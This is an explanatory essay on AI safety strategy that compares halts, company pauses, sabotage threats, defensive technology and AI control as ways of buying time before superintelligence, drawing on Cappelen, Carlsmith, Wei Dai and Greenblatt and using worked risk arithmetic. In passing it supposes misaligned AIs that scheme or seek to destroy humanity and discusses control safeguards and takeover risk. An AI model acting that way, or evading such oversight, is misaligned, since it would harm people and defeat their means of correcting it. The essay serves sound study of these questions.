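| AI control | Limits on what AIs can do, and close monitoring | Until AIs outgrow the safeguards | Research that makes AI advisers trustworthy | Good evidence that the advisers deserve trust | None, unless safeguards can hold any AI |
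| Threat of sabotage | Fear of losing a project to a rival's attack | Some years | Agreeing on inspections and joint development | A verified agreement | None |

Most of the exit conditions involve the same unsolved problem, which is how to make more capable AI trustworthy. A halt and AI control both end when people can do this, and a standoff ends in an agreement whose members will still have to do it. Defence is a partial exception, because air filters and secure software work against human attackers whether or not anyone solves alignment.

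### Counting them as success stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count a permanent ban on AI research as a complete way for humanity to survive. They start from the argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. People survive only if one of those claims is false, and they describe four ways that could happen. In a "technical plateau", the science is too hard. In a "cultural plateau", humanity bans the research. In "alignment", powerful AIs exist but don't have goals that lead them to destroy people. In "oversight", some AIs do have such goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

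The ban ranks equally with alignment, but it has to meet a demanding standard. Cappelen and colleagues judge survival over a few thousand years, so they look for a ban that is an equilibrium, meaning roughly that nobody who could upset it has enough reason to. Their mildest version permits current systems and forbids AGI, though they worry that the line between them would be fuzzy. A stricter one forbids machine learning altogether, and the strictest might outlaw programming languages. They think AI accidents could lead the world to accept a ban, much as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but they point out that no such lesson has shaped a technology for as long as a thousand years.

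A world without programming languages could survive in this sense and still be a sad outcome. Carlsmith would call it a costly non-failure. Katzke and Bullock, who set out their theories of victory for Convergence Analysis, would ask whether people could still change course. Keeping that option open is hard to combine with stability, because making a ban easier to lift for good reasons also makes it easier to lift for bad ones. A permanent halt can be an end state only if it can last for centuries and a wiser generation could still end it.

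A temporary ban is not one of the four stories. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance of each story assuming that the earlier ones have failed. If, for illustration, the chances were 10% for a technical plateau, 10% for a permanent ban, 50% for alignment and 20% for oversight, the chance that all four fail would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 32%. A ban that collapses after 20 years counts as a failure here. But if every failed ban lasted that long, and researchers used the time to raise the chance of alignment from 50% to 70%, the risk would fall to about 19%. Removing any chance of a permanent ban from the original example would raise the risk only from 32% to 36%. In this example, a ban therefore does much more good by lasting 20 years than by its small chance of lasting forever, a benefit that the list of stories alone doesn't show.

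The oversight story shows that AI control could be an end state only if its safeguards held for thousands of years, however capable or misaligned AIs became. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that fallible people and tools can be so reliable. They also expect researchers to keep making AI more powerful for as long as it seems safe, so the safeguards would have to contain increasingly capable systems. Supporters of control mostly agree, since they claim only that it works within a limited range of capability. Control could last indefinitely if somebody also kept AI within that range, but its success would then depend largely on a halt to capability growth.

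That leaves the permanent halt and lasting defensive superiority as the clearest candidates. If a success story must leave no work unfinished, only these two might qualify, but the same rule would exclude three of Wei Dai's five types. The Pivotal Tool, the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver and the Research Assistant can all leave alignment unsolved, so only the Sovereign Singleton and the Corrigible Contender would remain.

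Wei Dai's own criterion was only that a strategy help towards a good outcome, and time-buying strategies easily meet it. But so do OpenAI's 11 days of repairs, which nobody would describe as a way for humanity to get through the arrival of superintelligence.

I think most of the difficulty in classifying these cases comes from comparing a success story, which is a whole scenario, with a halt, which is usually one event in it.

 

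*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, tells a complete story of this kind, centred on delay. In its recommended scenario, Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the two countries make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. People then spend a cautious decade solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. In 2040 they hand over to AIs that they hope they have aligned. Without this handover, Plan A would describe a ten-year treaty but not what came after it.

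### Counting them as steps towards something else

Carlsmith offers the most developed version of the view that buying time is an intermediate goal. He separates what people can change from what they can't. The "problem profile" is the set of fixed technical facts, such as which kinds of training lead AIs to scheme. The "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles on which a civilisation would avoid losing control. The overall chance of avoiding failure is the probability of each problem profile multiplied by the chance of avoiding failure under it, summed over all the profiles.

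Suppose there is a 40% chance that alignment is easy, a 40% chance that it is fairly hard and a 20% chance that it is extremely hard. A civilisation that can handle only the easy case has a 40% chance of coming through. If a five-year halt would let it handle the fairly hard case as well, the halt doubles that chance to 80%. A sixth year would add nothing unless it brought the extremely hard case closer. (These figures are illustrative, and real problem profiles would not come in three neat sizes.)

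Carlsmith does not insist on a plan that works in every case, because a civilisation that prepared for somebody turning an old iPhone into a superintelligence might end up with a very coercive world government. But he is also disturbed by how many approaches seem to amount to dying if the problem is hard.

He then describes a simple model of competence. Each developer has a capability frontier, which is the most powerful AI it has developed or deployed, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful AI it could develop and deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation shows where the frontier and the edge of the range are, and capability restraint holds the frontier back. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave partly covered in toxic slime. The explorers have a heat lamp to melt the slime and a weak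 flashlight to find it, and they need the patience to stand still until the slime melts.

In this model, a halt, a company pause and a threat of sabotage all hold back the frontier. Defensive technology and AI control extend the safety range, meaning people can safely build a more powerful system. Defensive technology does this by making the world harder to attack, and control does it, up to a limit, by giving the system fewer ways to cause harm.

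In a made-up example of how the two approaches interact, the frontier is at 60 today, the edge of the safety range is at 70 and superintelligence is at 100. The frontier normally advances by 10 points a year and the safety range by 4.

| Policy | When the frontier leaves the safety range |
|---|---|
| No restraint | After 1.7 years, at level 77 |
| One-year halt, starting now | After 3.3 years, at level 83 |
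| Halt of three and a half years | Not before superintelligence, which arrives after 7.5 years |
| The same halt, but safety research runs at half speed during it | After 6.3 years, at level 88 |
| No halt, but AI assistants double the speed of safety research | Not before superintelligence, which arrives after 4 years |

The one-year halt postpones the danger by 20 months because safety research continues while the frontier does not advance, but the frontier still eventually leaves the range. The longer halt reaches superintelligence only if researchers can work at full speed without newer models to study. The last row is the most hopeful version of the case for AI control. If the assistants also doubled the speed of capabilities research, the frontier would leave the range after only ten months.

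Real developers have different frontiers and safety ranges, so one careless company can cause a disaster even if all the others stay within their safety ranges. Carlsmith therefore includes shared research, common tests, enforcement and the wider world's defences. He also includes what he calls backdrop capacity, such as wealth, health, public debate and working institutions. This makes Wei Dai's Interim Quality-of-Life Improver more important than it first seemed. An AI that cures diseases does not align anything, but people in a healthier, better-governed world might handle the rest of the problem better.

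The intermediate goals on Carlsmith's list are:

- a global pause or halt on frontier AI;
- enhanced human labour, for instance from people whose minds run as software;
- safe access to useful AI labour short of superintelligence, above all AIs that do alignment research;
- AI labour that makes a global pause easier to negotiate and enforce;
- a new ability to prove that AI systems have certain safety properties;
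- great progress in understanding what happens inside AI systems;
- a powerful coalition that takes safety seriously;
- a regime in which rivals restrain one another through sabotage or the threat of it;
- a moratorium on particular kinds of AI, such as autonomous general agents;
- much better ways to understand and forecast the risks.

People can work towards several of these at once, and one may lead to another. Carlsmith understands the strategy of MIRI's leaders as a global pause followed by enhanced human labour. That pause may need a shorter one before it, since MIRI suggests that a short-term pause would give governments time to put a stable, long-term moratorium in place. A list of success stories would make these pauses look like alternatives, while classifying them as intermediate goals shows that they are steps on one route.

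### What a halt adds to the odds

Counting a temporary halt as a success story can give it credit for a success that has not happened yet. Suppose a halt has a 20% chance of holding and, if it holds, researchers have a 50% chance of finding a solution before it ends. The chance that this path leads to a good outcome is 10%, not 20%. The mistake is easier to make when one pause leads to another. If a short pause had a 50% chance of leading to that halt, the chance of it leading to a good outcome this way would be 5%.

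But the halt adds less than the 10%, because things might have gone well without it. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 25% both if nobody attempts a halt and if an attempt fails.

| What one might count | Figure |
|---|---|
| The halt holds | 20% |
| The halt holds and a solution follows | 10% |
| A good outcome by any route, if somebody attempts the halt | 30% |
| A good outcome if nobody attempts it | 25% |
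| What the attempt adds | 5 percentage points |

Five points would be an enormous benefit, but it is a quarter of the figure a careless supporter might quote. An attempt could also do harm. If a failed halt made rivals more suspicious and cut the chance of a good outcome from 25% to 15%, the overall chance would be 22%. With these numbers, an attempt helps only if the chance of a good outcome after a failure stays above about 19%.

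"Precondition" is too strong a word if it means that nothing good can happen without buying time, since people may manage without a halt if alignment turns out to be easy. Carlsmith's looser idea of a goal that makes the rest of the path much easier avoids this problem. He criticises talk of "pivotal acts" on related grounds, because many people can each make the world a little safer, and no single improvement has to be the one that saves it.

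Time-buying measures can also lead to success by several paths. During a halt, people might solve alignment themselves, get help from AI, or enhance human researchers. The 50% in the example could be the sum of a 20% chance that unaided human work succeeds first, a 25% chance that AI help does, and a 5% chance that enhancement does. Having several paths makes the halt more useful than it would be with only one, but its supporters should still be able to name some and say how likely they are.

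The reception of Plan A shows how far people can disagree about the next step while supporting the same measure. Plan A proposes a slowdown in the hope that it ends with safe superintelligence. Soares doubts that the plan would work as written, because he expects humans and AIs working together on alignment to converge on wrong answers. But as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he thinks the attempt could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut everything down.

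A permanent halt fits this view less well, because it is not a step towards anything. Chris Leong commented on Carlsmith's essay that some waypoints are endgames and some are not, and that one strategy may treat as an endgame what another treats as a waypoint. Carlsmith's own framing supports Leong's point. Carlsmith admits that in a sense all of it concerns a kind of waystation, since he plans only as far as safe access to the benefits of a minimal form of superintelligence.

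The distinction is partly factual, because whether a halt can last for centuries depends on chips, algorithms and governments, whatever its supporters intend. But if one person supports a treaty as a ten-year measure and another supports the same treaty as a permanent one, they should judge it by different standards.

### Treating time as a separate axis

Shah thought the amount of global coordination could vary within one success story. Greenblatt (2025) systematically varies something similar in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorting plans by how much political will there is to deal with misalignment and how much lead time that provides for safety work.

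| Plan | Who is willing to act | Lead time | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments that cooperate internationally | About ten years | Invest heavily in safety and develop AI slowly |
| B | The US government | One to three years | Concentrate on safety |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months | Spend its lead on misalignment, then hand over quickly to AIs |
| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | Use limited computing power to get research out of AIs and prepare a handover that might be safe |
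| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to create political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Despite Plan A's lower risk, he thinks efforts should mainly go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

That can make sense, because the risk under each plan is conditional on the world being in a position to follow it. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of Plan A by one percentage point, in a world that would otherwise have followed Plan E. Greenblatt's estimates put the risk 68 points lower under Plan A than under Plan E, so the campaign lowers the total risk by 0.68 points. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that a company ends up in something like Plan C or D, and that some technical work lowers the risk there by two points. That work lowers the total risk by one point. All the inputs except Greenblatt's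 two risk estimates are invented, and a more successful campaign would reverse the result. But the 93% chance of avoiding takeover under Plan A is conditional on following that plan, just as the 50% chance of a solution during a halt is conditional on the halt, so neither is a forecast.

The 68-point gap also reflects more than the value of ten extra years, because under Plan A people cooperate and care about safety. If an earthquake destroyed the main chip factories, AI companies might get several extra years without becoming any more careful. They would have part of Plan A's lead time but Plan E's attitude, and nobody should expect the risk to fall anywhere near 7%. A useful axis would have to separate how much time people have from how willing they are to use it.

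The AI Futures Project uses a similar set of letters for its scenarios. Plan A is the coordinated slowdown, and Plan B is to gain a buffer by sabotaging other countries' efforts. In Plan C the leader uses its lead to work on safety, and in Plan D everyone races. Mowshowitz reports that the authors also consider a complete shutdown, Plan S, but don't recommend it because they think it would be unstable and hard to win support for. They expect an agreement to last longer if AI keeps advancing and people share in the benefits.

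If they are right, a stricter measure can buy less time. Suppose a shutdown had a 15% chance of collapsing each year and a slowdown had a 5% chance. The shutdown would have about a 20% chance of lasting ten years, and the slowdown about 60%. A supporter of Plan S could reply that a slowdown loses some of the time it gains, because capabilities keep advancing. In Plan A, according to Rodriguez and Cox, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. Ten years of such rapid change would not feel much like a pause, and alignment researchers would have to work on systems that kept changing.

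Despite these complications, the axis makes the 2019 list more informative. Neither Wei Dai nor Greenblatt combined the two schemes, so the entries below are this reference's illustrative judgements about how each type might go with three different amounts of time.

| 2019 type | Less than a year | One to three years | About ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Singleton | Designers gamble on a hasty specification of human values | Designers can test parts of it, but a mistake may still be permanent | People have time to discuss what they value and whether they want a sovereign at all |
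| Pivotal Tool | Operators may have to act before they have tested it | Operators can test it and agree on who gives the commands | An agreement already blocks dangerous projects, so there is less need for the tool |
| Corrigible Contender | The least careful competitor sets the pace | Developers can agree on some common precautions | Better safety methods may cost little capability, so careful systems can compete |
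| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | There is hardly any interim to improve | Some early benefits help to keep the agreement popular | Limited AI can make a real difference to health and science |
| Research Assistant | Developers hand over to advisers they barely know | Developers can test the advisers and correct some mistakes | People can check much of the work and change direction if it fails |

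A plan to aim for a Corrigible Contender is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how much time is involved. With a few months, the story is close to an ordinary race, but with ten years it might be a reasonable way to keep power from becoming concentrated.

Time may matter more than the type of AI if research reduces risk quickly. Suppose a Sovereign Singleton carries an 80% risk today and a Research Assistant 30%, and that research cuts each risk by 15% a year. The Research Assistant's risk is about 28% after six months, while the Sovereign Singleton's is about 16% after ten years. The most ambitious type is then safer after ten years of research than one of the least ambitious types is after six months. If research cuts the risks by only 2% a year, the Sovereign Singleton's risk is still about 65% after ten years, and choosing a less ambitious type reduces the risk far more than waiting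 does.

### Where the axis breaks down

A permanent halt has no place in the crossed table. The columns show how long people wait before building something, and under a permanent halt they never build it. An added column for an endless wait would have only one entry, the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver, which would no longer be interim. Lasting defensive superiority is also hard to place, because once people have had time to achieve it, it could protect them alongside several of the types.

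The axis also treats time as something people have before the story starts, but in three of the types they may gain it during the story and so move from the left of the table to the right. In Arbital's upload example of a Pivotal Tool, operators who began with only a few months' lead could gain decades of research time within days. Greenblatt's AI advisers could lengthen a one-month lead. In the interim story, the agreement that provides the time is itself part of the story.

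The most serious problem is that strategies that buy the same amount of time can leave different people in charge. Suppose three worlds each gain three years. In the first, the United States and China agree to slow down and share their research. In the second, the United States gains the time by sabotaging Chinese projects. In the third, one company is three years ahead and uses its lead to work on safety. All three could end up with equally good alignment research. But the first has two governments with some practice in checking each other, the second has an angry nuclear power that has fallen behind, and in the third a few executives may decide what happens next.

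These differences affect how likely success is as well as who benefits from it. A government that expects to be powerless after the delay has a reason to end it early, through a secret project or an attack. *AI 2040* seems to take this into account. Mowshowitz describes its Plan A as including joint control over the supply of chips, universal auditing of data centres and complete transparency about research, so that each side can see that the other is keeping the deal. This transparency would remove some of the leading country's advantage, which might make the resulting decade safer.

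The motive for a delay matters too. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that leaders might ban AI after careful thought either because they decide that building it would be wrong or because they realise that it could upset an order that favours them. The two bans could look the same for the first ten years. But leaders who banned AI to protect their own position would have little reason to lift the ban when researchers announced that they had solved alignment.
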